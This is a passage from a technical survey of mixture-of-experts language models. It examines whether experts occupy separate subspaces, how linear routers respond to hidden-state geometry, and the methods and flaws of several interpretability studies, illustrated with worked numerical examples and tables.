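so an expert gets more weight when more of the hidden state lies in its subspace. The number κₑ controls how strongly this matters for that expert. A penalty in the training loss discourages overlap between the subspaces.

In a model with 350 million parameters, each of the eight experts had a 48-dimensional subspace of the 768-dimensional stream, so all eight could have been orthogonal. Without the penalty, the largest overlap between two experts was still 0.72, on a scale where 1 means identical. It was 0.28 with a moderate penalty and 0.10 with a strict one. All three versions of the model predicted text about equally well. A good measurement should rank them correctly by overlap, but its values may differ from these because the penalty acts on the router's subspaces and the hidden states can also vary along other directions.

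Shihab and colleagues also generate artificial tokens from known subspaces in 128 dimensions, so the recovered subspaces can be compared exactly with the true ones. The tokens have variance 1 along each direction inside their expert's subspace and either 0.1 or 0.5 along each direction outside it. If the subspaces have 16 dimensions and each expert has 2,048 tokens, PCA should recover the true subspace with a mean squared cosine of about 0.99 when the outside variance is 0.1 and about 0.89 when it is 0.5. These estimates come from adding up the sampling error in the earlier formula over the 112 outside directions. A pipeline that scores much lower has a bug.

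The paper reports that an ordinary top-1 router assigned 82.4% of the easy tokens in this task to the right expert, but such a router could not exceed 50%. Each subspace is equally likely to produce x and −x, and a router that only takes dot products can't send both to the same expert, because negating x reverses the order of the logits. The experiment must therefore differ from its description in some way.

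*EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) separates groups of experts by subject. During training, the router picks a pool of experts for each document, and every token in the document must use experts from that pool. When Wang and colleagues kept only the 25% of experts most relevant to a subject, accuracy fell by about 1 percentage point, compared with 10 in a standard MoE with the same architecture and training data. These similarities make the two models unusually well suited to a controlled comparison. Subspaces of experts from different groups should be further apart in EMO than in the standard model. If they aren't, either groups of experts can be useful separately without having separate subspaces, or the measurement fails to detect the separation.

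Monet offers a check in the other direction. Park, Ahn and colleagues (2024), in *Monet*, put 262,144 experts in each layer by combining parts. In one version, 512 reading halves and 512 writing halves combine into

Eᵢⱼ(x) = Vⱼ σ(Uᵢx + bᵢ) + cⱼ

Two experts with the same i have identical neurons, and two with the same j write through the same matrix, Vⱼ. The method should therefore show complete overlap between the full writing subspaces of experts that share Vⱼ. Park and colleagues nevertheless find that groups of experts hold mutually exclusive knowledge, so separate knowledge doesn't require separate directions.

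### A protocol for the test

In order, the test would run as follows.

1. Choose the place to test (inputs, outputs or later use), the ranks and two corpora before looking at any results.
2. Run the pipeline on artificial data with known subspaces, then on Monet, EMO and EMO's standard counterpart.
3. Record hidden states, routes, gate weights and separate expert outputs in a single run of the model, and set aside some documents for testing.
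4. Fit centred subspaces with equal numbers of tokens per expert. Drop any rank at which two halves of the same expert disagree badly.
5. Compare the angles between experts with those for random subspaces, shuffled routes and both kinds of pseudo-expert.
6. Repeat the comparison for the outputs of different experts on the same tokens, and for tokens near the selection boundary.
7. Train the separate and shared SAEs, and fill in the grid of reconstruction errors.
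8. Fit a lens for each expert if the claim extends to how later layers use the outputs.

Steps 4 and 5 take little compute and can refute the strictest version of the claim, but they can't confirm any version, because input subspaces always include the effect of sorting. Confirmation requires steps 6 and 7. The table gives results for outputs because these depend on what the experts compute.

| Version of the claim | Result that would confirm it | Result that would refute it |
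|---|---|---|
| Disjoint subspaces | On the same tokens, the mean squared cosine is close to zero at a rank that covers most of the variance, and one expert's SAE explains almost nothing of another's outputs | The overlap is clearly above zero after allowing for noise |
| Distinct but overlapping subspaces | On the same tokens, experts overlap less than two halves of one expert do, and each expert's subspace explains its own new outputs better than another expert's subspace of equal rank does | Experts overlap as much as two halves of one expert do |
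| One dictionary, used to different degrees | A shared SAE not much larger than a single expert's SAE matches the separate ones, and experts activate its latents at different rates on the same tokens | The shared SAE needs almost as many latents as all the separate ones together, or the experts activate its latents at the same rates |

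## What does the router respond to?

The router determines which hidden states reach each expert. It is the simplest part of an MoE layer. Each logit is a dot product of the hidden state with one learned vector, so researchers can prove some facts about routing instead of only measuring it.

### Similar hidden states get similar logits

Let R be the matrix whose rows are a layer's router vectors, so that Rx is the list of logits for a hidden state x. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* proves a limit on how far apart the logits of two tokens can be:

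‖Rx − Rx′‖ ≤ ‖RΠ‖ · ‖Π(x − x′)‖ + ‖R(I − Π)(x − x′)‖

Here Π projects a vector onto the main directions of the hidden states, and ‖RΠ‖ is the largest factor by which the router can stretch a vector along them. The proof splits x − x′ into a part along the main directions and a remainder, then uses the triangle inequality. If the main directions cover most of the variation, the last term is small.

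Using only the main directions makes the limit much tighter. Suppose the router vectors are (0.1, 0, 5) and (0, 0.1, −5), and the hidden states vary only along the first two axes. Over all directions, the router can stretch a vector by a factor of up to 7.07, so a bound based on all directions would allow two hidden states a distance of 2 apart to have logits up to 14.1 apart. Along the first two axes, the factor is only 0.1, so the limit is 0.2.

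The paper checked this in the middle layer of five models by comparing all pairs of tokens in 16 web texts. Similar hidden states always got similar logits, but very different ones only sometimes did. Similarity of hidden states is therefore sufficient for similar logits but not necessary, although the paper's abstract describes it as both. Similar logits also don't guarantee the same route, since a tiny difference can change the selection when two experts are nearly tied for the last slot.

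The paper concludes that expert specialisation comes from the geometry of the hidden states, not from the routing architecture. Its results on written solutions to 30 competition mathematics problems fit this conclusion. For each solution, it found the smallest set of experts that handled 80% of the expert assignments. The sets for two different models' solutions to the same problem overlapped by about 60% (experts in both sets, divided by experts in either). The sets for one model's solutions to different problems overlapped about as much, so which model wrote a solution seems to matter as much as which problem it solves.

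The 60% overlap does not by itself show that the sets are similar. If a layer used its experts evenly, each set would contain 80% of them, and two random sets of that size would overlap by about 67%.

Routing also depends on whether a model is processing a prompt or generating text. In the later layers of GPT-OSS-20B, an exam question and an encyclopedia passage about Wimbledon activated nearly the same experts while the model processed them, but the patterns diverged once it began to answer. A researcher who collects routed sets only from prompts could therefore miss differences that appear during generation.

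### Routers and experts learn from the same tokens

The bound holds for any linear router, even one with random weights, so it doesn't explain which directions a trained router responds to. In *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts*, Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva (2026) look for the explanation in the gradients.

When a token with hidden state x goes to expert i, plain gradient descent changes the expert's router vector r and each of its neurons' reading directions w by multiples of x:

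r ← r + ax

w ← w + bx

This follows from the chain rule. The logit and the neuron's input are both dot products with x, and the derivative of v·x with respect to v is x. Over training, r and w each become their starting value plus a weighted sum of the hidden states that the expert processed. Ahrac and colleagues call this relationship *geometric coupling*.

The weights a and b can have different signs, so coupling doesn't guarantee that r and w point the same way. Suppose an expert processes two tokens, (1, 0) and (0, 1). If the router vector adds both, it moves by (1, 1), but a neuron that adds the first and subtracts the second moves by (1, −1), which is orthogonal. Ahrac and colleagues accept that the alignment isn't guaranteed under AdamW, the variant of Adam they trained their models with.

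The argument also assumes that tokens the expert did not process don't affect r. This is true if the model applies the softmax only to the selected experts' logits. If it applies the softmax to all the logits first and doesn't rescale afterwards, as in DeepSeekMoE, every logit affects the gate weights, so every router vector gets a gradient from every token.

Ahrac and colleagues tested the idea by running 1,000 Wikipedia titles through OLMoE-1B-7B, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In all three models, selected experts with higher logits tended to have larger inputs to their neurons. They also compared selected experts with unselected ones. The table gives the difference in the size of the neurons' inputs, in standard deviations, for the two matrices that read from the stream.

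| Model | W_gate | W_up |
|---|---|---|
| OLMoE-1B-7B | +0.47 | +0.29 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | +0.17 | −0.01 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | +0.01 | +0.28 |

Only OLMoE shows a clear difference for both matrices. The measure also doesn't distinguish neurons that read along r from those that read along −r, whose input is large and negative whenever the logit is large and positive. This may be why the result is compatible with *Confidence-Adaptive SwiGLU*, which found that router vectors point away from the reading directions of their experts' gates.

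An intervention gives stronger evidence. Ahrac and colleagues removed the part of x along r from each selected expert's input, one OLMoE layer at a time, while keeping the routes and gate weights fixed. For comparison, they removed control directions that came from the same expert's weights and were orthogonal to r. In 15 of 16 layers, removing the part along r harmed next-token prediction 1.6 to 54 times as much as removing a typical control direction. In the remaining layer, it slightly improved prediction.

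So experts rely on the direction the router uses to select them. But this direction may not be specific to one expert, because different experts' router vectors can share a large component. If r lies mostly along this shared component, the controls can contain little of it, since they are orthogonal to r. Removing another expert's router vector would be a better control, because it would show whether an expert depends on its own direction in particular.

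### Load balancing and the common direction

Router vectors might share a direction partly because of the load-balancing loss. The loss includes the average probability the router assigns to each expert, so for every token, its gradient adds a multiple of the token's hidden state to every router vector, including those of experts that didn't process the token. Hidden states have a nonzero average, and Ahrac and colleagues argue that all the router vectors accumulate some of it.

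One experiment compared two models, each with about a billion parameters and 64 routed experts per layer. One was trained with the balancing loss and the other with a balancing bias for each expert. In three layers, the average cosine between router vectors was 0.63, 0.63 and 0.57 with the loss, and 0.32, 0.18 and 0.13 with the bias. The first model also had a second added loss, the router z-loss, so the difference may not come entirely from the balancing method.

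Ahrac and colleagues conclude that the balancing loss breaks the coupling and leaves the softmax with less information for distinguishing experts. The cosines alone don't show this. For example, the router vectors (3, 1, 0) and (3, 0, 1) have a cosine of 0.9, but their common part adds the same amount to both logits, so it affects neither the selection nor the softmax. Subtracting their average leaves (0, 0.5, −0.5) and (0, −0.5, 0.5), which point in opposite directions. The models' perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was also almost the same, at 15.09 with the loss and 15.01 with the bias.

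*The Myth of Expert Specialization* proves a related result. It writes each hidden state as x = μ + ξ, where μ is common to all tokens and ξ varies. For small logits, if a router nearly minimises the balancing loss, μ must add almost the same amount to every expert's logit. The two vectors above meet this condition when μ is (1, 0, 0), since μ then adds 3 to both logits. The condition also holds if μ adds nothing to any logit, which is closer to what the paper reports in the deeper layers of GPT-OSS-20B. There was no such pattern in a model trained without the loss, but that model also used a different optimiser.

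Ahrac and colleagues then asked how much of a learned router they could replace with plain clustering. In their *K-means router*, each expert has a running average of the hidden states it has received, and each token goes to the experts whose averages have the highest cosine similarity with it, after a balancing bias is applied. Nothing in the router learns by gradient descent. Perplexity rose only from 15.01 to 15.40. The increase was concentrated in rare tokens and in tokens near the selection boundary, which an average describes poorly.

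If a learned router does little more than cluster hidden states, then the controls described earlier, which use pseudo-experts made by clustering, give a realistic estimate of the selection effect.

### The part of the hidden state that the router cannot read

A router with 128 vectors can read at most 128 directions. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, where the stream has 2,048 dimensions, at least 1,920 dimensions have no effect on the logits. Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026), in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, use this to split each hidden state exactly:

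x = x_vis + x_blind

Ye and colleagues project the hidden state x onto the span of the router vectors to get x_vis, and call the remainder x_blind. With router vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), for example, the hidden state (4, 2, 7) splits into (4, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 7). Changing the 7 doesn't affect either logit. They call the visible part *control* and the rest *content*. "Control" is slightly too broad, because the visible part can include a direction that raises all logits equally and so doesn't change their ranking.

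In six models, they trained *probes* (simple classifiers) to predict a token's top expert from each part. The accuracies are approximate.

| Part of the hidden state | Top expert in this layer | Top expert in the next layer |
|---|---|---|
| Visible to the router | 99% | 35% |
| Invisible to the router | 67% | 65% |

The 99% confirms that the split works, since the visible part completely determines the logits. The 67% is more surprising, because the invisible part can't influence the choice. It must therefore be correlated with the visible part.

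Ye and colleagues infer that routing relies on different information from one layer to the next, and that experts turn content into the next layer's control. They suggest that 35% accuracy is close to no information, but it is well above chance. These models have between 32 and 128 experts per layer, so a random guess would be right 1% to 3% of the time if all experts were used equally often. In Qwen3, the invisible part also has at least 15 times as many dimensions as the visible part, which could help it predict the next layer. Comparing random subspaces of equal size would be fairer.

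Even within the visible part, a few coordinates have a large influence. The 2% of the stream's coordinates with the largest values predicted the top expert with 38% to 78% accuracy, depending on the model and layer. Random sets of the same size gave 1% to 4%.

In *Understanding Cross-Layer Contributions to Mixture-of-Experts Routing in LLMs*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) split each router logit, as described earlier, into contributions from the token's embedding, attention and earlier MoE layers. They measure a component's influence by the variance of its contributions across the experts. In a layer with four experts, a component that adds 2 to every logit has a variance of zero and can't change the route, while one that adds 1, −1, 0 and 0 has a variance of 0.5. High variance doesn't guarantee an effect, since two components can cancel each other out.

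One analysis measured what influences routing in Mixtral-8x7B, Qwen3-30B-A3B, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and OLMoE, using the first 32 tokens of web texts. The token's embedding strongly influenced routing in the earliest layers, but its influence faded quickly. After that, earlier MoE layers usually influenced routing more than attention did. In OLMoE, two individual experts in early layers affected routing across many later layers, so at least some of the information routers use persists through the model.

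A router that responds to the outputs of earlier experts will sort tokens partly by their earlier routes, which complicates the comparison of input subspaces. The sets of tokens routed to two experts could differ because different experts processed those tokens several layers earlier.

### Does routing follow meaning?

If hidden states encode what a word means in context, routing should depend on that meaning to some extent. Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues tested this in six models, including DeepSeek-R1, Mixtral and Llama 4, in *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models* (2025). They used about 1,000 pairs of sentences that contain the same word, such as "carry" in "carry your camping gear" and "sound carries well over water". The word has the same meaning in some pairs and different meanings in others.

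They counted the experts that the two uses had in common and corrected the count for chance. Two random sets of k experts out of N share k²/N on average, so the score for o shared experts is

(o − k²/N) / (k − k²/N)

For example, when the router picks 8 of 256 experts per token, two tokens share 0.25 experts on average by chance, and sharing 4 gives a score of 0.48. All six models had more overlap when the meaning was the same. A second experiment kept the sentence and replaced the word, and again a substitute with the same meaning led to more overlap than one with a different meaning. The differences tended to be largest in the middle layers but were only a few hundredths on this scale, so meaning has a real but small effect on routing.

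Ye and colleagues likewise found that, in the middle layers, information about a token's language, identity and position was almost entirely in the part that the router can't read. They then recorded each token's top expert in nine middle layers of GPT-OSS-20B. Tokens with the same sequence of top experts often had related meanings, even across languages. For example, the English word "overseas" shared a sequence with two Chinese words for it.

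With 32 experts per layer, there are about 35 trillion possible paths, so tokens that share one will probably be alike in some way. Comparing the two parts of the hidden state is more informative. Ye and colleagues clustered each part separately in every layer, then grouped tokens that shared the same clusters across all layers. Samples of 10 tokens per group contained an average of 4.3 different tokens for the visible part and 1.1 for the invisible part. The visible part therefore groups different words by function, while the invisible part mostly groups repetitions of one word. *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) also found paths that mainly handled punctuation, people's names or verbs of speech, both with ordinary routing and with its own method.

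These results are about sequences of experts. Individual experts still receive unrelated kinds of token.

### The Superposed Specialisation Hypothesis

*RouterInterp* suggests that this mixture arises because text contains far more narrow topics and constructions than a layer has experts, so each expert must handle many of them. Under the *Domain Specialisation Hypothesis*, an expert's topics are related, as anatomy and diseases are, while under the *Superposed Specialisation Hypothesis* they are mostly unrelated. For example, *RouterInterp* describes one expert that responds to preprocessor commands in C code and to herbs and spices.

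To see what predicts routing, the study fed the latents of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) into a separate classifier for each expert. It scored the classifiers by macro-F1, the average across experts of a score that penalizes both missed selections and false alarms. A perfect score is 1, and always predicting "selected" would score about 0.22 in GPT-OSS-20B, where each expert receives about one token in eight.

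| Predictor, layer 12 of GPT-OSS-20B | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Current token | 0.30 |
| Current and previous token | 0.36 |
| Largest principal components | 0.54 |
| Largest coordinates of the stream | 0.59 |
| SAE latents | 0.73 |

These figures are from the October 2026 version of the paper, and earlier versions have different ones. The SAE's score ranged from 0.44 to 0.79 across five layers, and in layer 16 the stream's own coordinates did better. The SAE's input is the stream before the layer's attention, so it lacks whatever attention adds before the router runs.

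The study also grouped each expert's 20 most predictive latents by meaning, using about 50 clusters. All 20 would fall into one cluster if the expert had a single domain, and into about 16.6 if the latents were chosen at random. The average was 11.3 in layer 20 of GPT-OSS-20B, so an expert's features are somewhat related but far from a single domain.

The chance value of 16.6 assumes clusters of equal size, and unequal ones would bring it down towards 11.3. The study also assigned each latent to at most one expert. If several experts respond to the same medical features, this rule divides those features among them and makes each expert look less coherent. Because the rule removes any overlap in advance, the lists also can't show whether experts have features of their own.

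*RouterInterp* gives two arguments for why training would produce this arrangement. One is based on superposition, in which features interfere when they are present together, as A and C did in the pentagon example. C code and spices rarely occur together, so one expert can use the same neurons for both with little interference. Two medical topics would interfere more because they often appear together. This explains why the arrangement would work well, but not how gradient descent would find it.

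The other argument is based on load balancing. A small batch of training text may cover only a few subjects, but the balancing loss still pushes its tokens towards all the experts, so tokens on one subject have to spread across experts. OLMoE's developers trained it on batches of 4 million tokens, which would hold thousands of documents of ordinary length, so the argument is persuasive only if the loss applies to much smaller parts of a batch. If the argument is right, experts should be more coherent in Qwen3, whose developers balanced the load over a global batch. *RouterInterp* tested only OLMoE and GPT-OSS-20B, so it didn't check this.

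A single router vector can pick out several unrelated features, so the hypothesis need not conflict with a router that sends similar hidden states to the same experts. Suppose one feature has the direction (1, 0, 0), another has (0, 1, 0), and the router vector is (1, 1, 0). A token with either feature gets a logit of 1, even though the two hidden states are 90 degrees apart.

### Why separate routes don't require separate subspaces

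Superposed specialisation, in which one expert handles many unrelated features, makes the experts' input subspaces more likely to overlap. The hidden states routed to such an expert vary along many directions, and the more directions each expert's inputs cover, the more likely they are to share some with another expert's.

Even a perfectly sharp division of tokens can leave the subspaces identical. Suppose the coordinates of the hidden state are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. A router sends tokens with a positive first coordinate to expert A and all others to expert B. In both routed sets, the variance is 1 − 2/π, or about 0.36, along the first axis and 1 along every other axis. The two sets have different average hidden states, but centring removes that difference, so principal component analysis gives the same result for both experts.

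The same reasoning applies to layers with more experts. The route depends only on x_vis. If x_blind were independent of x_vis, the variance along at least 1,920 directions in Qwen3-30B-A3B would be the same in every expert's routed set. Each expert would still receive those directions, since its input is the whole of x.

Real hidden states aren't independent in this way, as the 67% accuracy from the invisible part shows. Routed sets can therefore differ along directions that the router never reads, though this is still a selection effect. Coupling doesn't close the gap either, because the intervention by Ahrac and colleagues concerns one direction per expert, while an expert in Qwen3 can read up to 1,536 directions.

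Studies of input subspaces could also use this split as a control by removing x_vis from every hidden state before comparing the experts. Any remaining separation would lie along directions the router can't read. It could still come from features that tend to occur with the ones the router reads, so the researcher would need to apply the same step to the pseudo-experts.

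## Do different experts read from different subspaces?

Two 2026 preprints measured the hidden states that trained experts receive. Tian and colleagues stress that the experts' input subspaces overlap, while Liu stresses that they are distinct. Both studies include Mixtral-8x7B, so at least part of the difference must come from their methods.

### Two experts compared with one

A distance of 0.8 between two experts' subspaces means little without some idea of what to expect. Tian and colleagues use the variation inside a single expert's routed set as a yardstick. Their *Expert Subspace Separation Index* (ESSI) is

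ESSI = (average distance between two experts' subspaces) / (average distance between an expert's subspace and its local subspaces)

The local subspaces come from the neighbourhoods of 256 similar hidden states described earlier, and all distances are chordal. An index of 1 means that two experts' subspaces differ from each other about as much as one expert's subspace differs from its local subspaces.

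The measurements cover three layers in each of six models, on a mixture of web text, Python code, scientific papers and chat. Over these 18 cases, the index ranged from 0.776 to 1.060, with a median of 0.969. The table's last column gives the index each model would have if its experts' subspaces were all orthogonal to each other.

| Model | Distance between experts | Variation within an expert | ESSI | ESSI if orthogonal |
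|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.68–0.73 | 0.85–0.89 | 0.78–0.86 | 1.12–1.17 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.81–0.84 | 0.83–0.88 | 0.94–0.98 | 1.14–1.20 |
| DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 0.78–0.80 | 0.79–0.83 | 0.95–1.01 | 1.21–1.27 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.82–0.86 | 0.80–0.84 | 1.02–1.03 | 1.19–1.25 |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 0.64–0.82 | 0.72–0.80 | 0.86–1.02 | 1.25–1.40 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.83–0.88 | 0.79–0.83 | 1.05–1.06 | 1.21–1.27 |

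The index cannot rise far above 1, because the variation within an expert is already large and no distance can exceed 1. Tian and colleagues argue that a strict division of directions would push the index well above 1, but in layer 24 of Qwen3-30B-A3B, where the index was 1.016, completely random subspaces would have scored only about 1.16.

The raw distances are better evidence of overlap, because distances between experts in the same layer are well below those between random subspaces. The experts' subspaces also overlap with the main directions of all the hidden states in their layer. The top 128 of these directions contained about 70% of a typical expert's subspace in Mixtral and 47% in Qwen3-30B-A3B, compared with 3% and 6% expected by chance.

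The index can also fall when an expert handles unrelated kinds of token, even if no other expert uses the same directions. Suppose one expert receives both C code and recipes, as the Superposed Specialisation Hypothesis would allow. Its code neighbourhoods and recipe neighbourhoods probably vary along different directions, which raises the variation within the expert and lowers the index.

Comparisons between models also need care because the sample sizes differed. The 256 neighbours came from samples of up to 4,096 hidden states for the three models at the bottom of the table, and up to 8,192 for the other three. A neighbourhood that takes up twice as much of its sample should look more like the whole sample, which reduces the variation within the expert and raises the index. This may partly explain why most of the values above 1 come from the bottom three models.

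The number of experts probably matters too. If the load is even, a Mixtral expert receives a quarter of all tokens and a Qwen3.6 expert receives one in 32. If the router chose experts at random, two Mixtral experts would share about 14% of their tokens, and two Qwen3.6 experts about 3%. Some of the overlap between Mixtral experts' subspaces therefore comes from estimating them from some of the same hidden states.

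### Does a token fit its own experts better?

Overlapping subspaces can still differ enough for the choice of expert to matter. Tian and colleagues combined the subspaces of each token's selected experts and measured how much of the hidden state the combined subspace did not explain. They then repeated the calculation with a different set of experts with similar loads.

The alternative sets left between 1.012 and 1.901 times as much unexplained as the selected experts did, with a median of 1.283. The largest ratio was in layer 7 of DeepSeek-MoE, where the selected experts left 10.2% unexplained and the alternatives left 19.3%. In layer 15 of Gemma 4, the selected experts had almost no advantage, leaving 13.0% unexplained compared with 13.2% for the alternatives.

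These ratios mix two things, because the calculation subtracts the experts' average hidden state before it measures the fit. Consider again a router that splits normally distributed hidden states by the sign of their first coordinate. In three dimensions, both experts have the same two main directions, the second and third axes, but their averages are (0.8, 0, 0) and (−0.8, 0, 0). For the token (1, 1, 1), which goes to expert A, the unexplained shares are:

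- expert A: 0.2² / (0.2² + 1 + 1) = 2%
- expert B: 1.8² / (1.8² + 1 + 1) = 62%

The ratio is about 32 even though the two subspaces are identical. A ratio above 1 does show that routing is related to the hidden state. But any router that groups similar tokens would produce such a ratio, and linear routers tend to group similar tokens regardless of what their experts compute.

### Do a token's experts complement one another?

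If each expert had its own part of the activation space, a token might need several experts because each covers a part of the hidden state that the others miss. Tian and colleagues call this *geometric complementarity*. To test it, they rank a token's experts by router score and check what each one adds to those ranked above it. The ranking is only for the analysis, since the experts run in parallel.

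After the experts in P have explained what they can of the hidden state, expert c explains a share q(c | P) of the remainder. The *two-by-two design* compares two candidates in two contexts. The candidates are the selected expert s and its rival r, the highest-scoring expert that the router did not select. The contexts are the set S of experts ranked above s and alternative sets W of the same size.

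Suppose a token's hidden state has a squared length of 10, split across five axes as 2, 3, 2, 1 and 2. The top-ranked expert covers axes 1 and 2, the selected expert covers axes 1, 2 and 3, and the rival covers axes 2 and 4. An alternative top-ranked expert covers none of them.

| Context | Selected expert explains | Rival explains | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | 2 of 5, or 40% | 1 of 5, or 20% | 20 points |
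| Alternative | 7 of 10, or 70% | 4 of 10, or 40% | 30 points |

The *interaction* is the difference between the two advantages:

D = [q(s | S) − q(r | S)] − [q(s | W) − q(r | W)]

The interaction here is −10 points, whereas complementarity would make it positive. The selected expert is better than the rival in both contexts, but it gains less from its actual partners because they already cover two of its three axes.

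The design covers every position after the first in three layers each of OLMoE, Mixtral and DeepSeek-MoE, 39 cases in total. In all 39, the selected expert outperformed its rival in the actual context, and the interaction was negative, with a 95% confidence interval entirely below zero. In the last layer of Mixtral, the selected expert's advantage was about 1.5 percentage points in the actual context and 9.9 in the alternative ones.

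When Tian and colleagues replaced a later expert and its context together, the selected expert looked worse than the controls in all 39 cases, but it looked better in all 39 when they replaced only the expert and kept the context fixed. Comparing whole routes, which changes both, could therefore wrongly suggest that routers choose their later experts badly.

The result is strong evidence against orthogonal subspaces in these layers. If the subspaces were orthogonal, an expert would explain the same absolute amount of the hidden state whatever came before it. A context that covered more of the token would leave less to explain, so both q values would rise. Instead, both were lower in the actual context in every case. A direction shared by all experts, such as the average hidden state, can't account for this, because the alternative contexts would cover it too.

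However, part of this overlap may come from tokens that the experts share. Experts that often run together share especially many, which makes their estimated subspaces more alike. Repeating the analysis with each token assigned to only one expert would show how much of the overlap this explains.

Much of the interaction also depends on how much the context explains. Tian and colleagues repeated the analysis using only alternative contexts that left almost exactly as much unexplained as the actual one. In the last layer of Mixtral, the interaction shrank from −8.4 points to −0.7. For OLMoE and Mixtral together, 20 of the 24 intervals were still below zero, but the stricter analysis kept less than 8% of the data.

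### Are experts with overlapping inputs redundant?

An expert that adds little to the coverage of the hidden state could still compute something useful. In the earlier test, Tian and colleagues added each token's experts one at a time, and 24 of 39 additions clearly improved prediction.

The improvement was clear at 17 of 21 steps in OLMoE, all 3 in Mixtral and 4 of 15 in DeepSeek-MoE. In the last layer of OLMoE, the first addition reduced the prediction error (the negative log-likelihood of the next token) by 0.091, which lowers perplexity by about 9%. The last addition reduced the error by 0.003. In Mixtral, no addition reduced it by more than 0.005.

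DeepSeek-MoE also has two shared experts, which stayed active throughout. They may contribute enough to the layer's output to make each routed expert less important.

These improvements could occur even if the experts computed the same thing. Suppose two experts are identical copies with gate weights of 0.73 and 0.27. The top-ranked one alone gives 73% of the layer's usual output, and adding its copy restores the rest. The model would probably predict better with both, unless the researcher had rescaled the remaining gate weight to 1. A sharper test would replace the later expert's output with the top-ranked expert's and keep the gate weights unchanged.

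In another test, Tian and colleagues replaced either the top-ranked expert or all the lower-ranked ones. Replacing the top-ranked expert did more damage in seven of nine layers. In the other two, both in OLMoE, replacing the seven lower-ranked experts did more. They also trained small models from scratch with equal computation per token, and using two narrow experts per token gave a lower loss than using one wide expert (5.12 against 5.23). This result supports using several experts per token, but it doesn't show what their subspaces look like.

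### Distances between the main directions

In a single-author preprint, Liu kept only the five main directions of each expert's hidden states. The table gives the average geodesic distance between the experts' subspaces, which can be at most 3.51, and the similarity of the experts' Jacobians. The two numbers in each pair come from different corpora.

| Model | Layer | Distance | Jacobian similarity |
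|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 3 | 2.06, 2.13 | 0.085, 0.064 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 16 | 2.54, 2.51 | 0.068, 0.062 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 29 | 2.48, 2.55 | 0.034, 0.041 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 3 | 2.50, 2.44 | 0.000, 0.001 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 16 | 2.42, 2.38 | 0.001, 0.000 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 22 | 2.69, 2.60 | 0.000, 0.000 |

The distances barely change from one corpus to the other, which is reassuring, but each corpus has only a little more than 16,000 tokens, by the paper's description. Qwen1.5-MoE sends each token to 4 of 60 experts, so an average expert would receive about 1,070 tokens from each corpus. Tian and colleagues would have excluded an expert with so few tokens. Without comparing two halves of one expert's tokens, we can't tell how much of the distance is noise.

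Liu also compares the experts with dense models. The first four principal components cover about 50% of the variance for an expert and less than 20% for a dense layer, and Liu infers that routing concentrates tokens in subspaces with fewer dimensions. But an expert receives only the tokens routed to it, while a dense layer receives all of them, and any subset of tokens chosen for similarity will tend to vary less than the whole, with or without experts. The models differ too, since Liu pairs Qwen1.5-MoE with Qwen2.5-1.5B, a dense model from a later generation.

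Multiplying hidden states by gate weights, as described earlier, could exaggerate the concentration further, because the gate weight is zero for tokens the expert never received. Suppose an expert receives a quarter of the tokens, with hidden states (10, 1, 0) and (10, −1, 0) and a constant gate weight of 0.5. The data then contain (5, 0.5, 0) and (5, −0.5, 0) for those tokens and zero vectors for the other three quarters.

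The variance is 4.69 along the first axis and 0.06 along the second, so about 99% of it lies along a direction in which the expert's actual inputs don't vary. Leaving out the zero rows would avoid this, but it's unclear from the paper's text whether the calculation left them out.

### What soft routing changes

In Liu's small transformer, the average distance fell from 2.46 (a typical angle of about 63 degrees) with top-2 routing to 0.48 (about 12 degrees) with fully soft routing.

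The paper's main text says that the experiment kept the expert parameters fixed while the routing changed, but an appendix says that the two models were trained independently. If the parameters were fixed, the experts computed the same functions in both conditions, and the subspaces moved apart largely because of how the router sorted the tokens. That would directly demonstrate a selection effect. If the models were trained independently, their hidden states could also differ for other reasons.

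### Is a Jacobian similarity near zero surprising?

An expert's Jacobian has one number for every pair of input and output dimensions, which is about 4.2 million numbers in Qwen1.5-MoE and 16.8 million in Mixtral. Liu averages each expert's Jacobians over tokens, flattens the average into a vector and takes the cosines between experts. For independent random vectors of these lengths, a typical cosine is 0.0005 or less in size. We would therefore expect an average cosine of zero from untrained experts with independent random weights.

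In an earlier study, Liu trained small networks on random inputs with unrelated random targets, so the experts had nothing to specialise in. The cosines between experts were still near zero, mostly between −0.01 and 0.015. Random matrices of the same size, 64 × 64, would typically give cosines of about 0.016 in magnitude, so the result is no different from chance. Similarity was also near zero under soft routing, when all experts received the same inputs.

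The study then used a small transformer trained on ordinary text. The average cosine was −0.04 with top-2 routing (standard deviation 0.24) and 0.07 with soft routing (standard deviation 0.56). With spreads that large, some pairs of experts must have been strongly aligned and others strongly opposed, so the near-zero averages are weak evidence about a typical pair.

In Mixtral, by contrast, the cosines are well above chance. *A Closer Look into Mixture-of-Experts in Large Language Models* found a similar pattern in the weights. Flattened weight matrices from different Mixtral experts had cosines of about 0.2 to 0.4, while those in DeepSeekMoE and Grok-1, both trained from scratch, were close to zero. Reordering the neurons to align the experts better barely changed Mixtral's cosines, so neurons in the same position already tended to correspond.

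This would make sense if Mixtral's developers upcycled it from a dense model, but they haven't disclosed how they trained it. According to *Sparse Upcycling* (2022), the copied experts should diverge as the router sends them different tokens. Identical copies start with a Jacobian similarity of 1, so a fall to between 0.03 and 0.09 would be evidence that training had made the experts' functions diverge.

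Even then, the values are low partly because of how matrices multiply. An expert's Jacobian is roughly the product of its reading and writing matrices. If each matrix has a cosine of 0.3 with its counterpart in another expert, and the matrices are otherwise random, the products have a cosine of about 0.09. The Jacobians can therefore look almost unrelated even when the weights are noticeably similar.

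A similarity of zero doesn't imply separate reading directions either. Take

J₁ = [1 0; 0 0] and J₂ = [0 0; 1 0]

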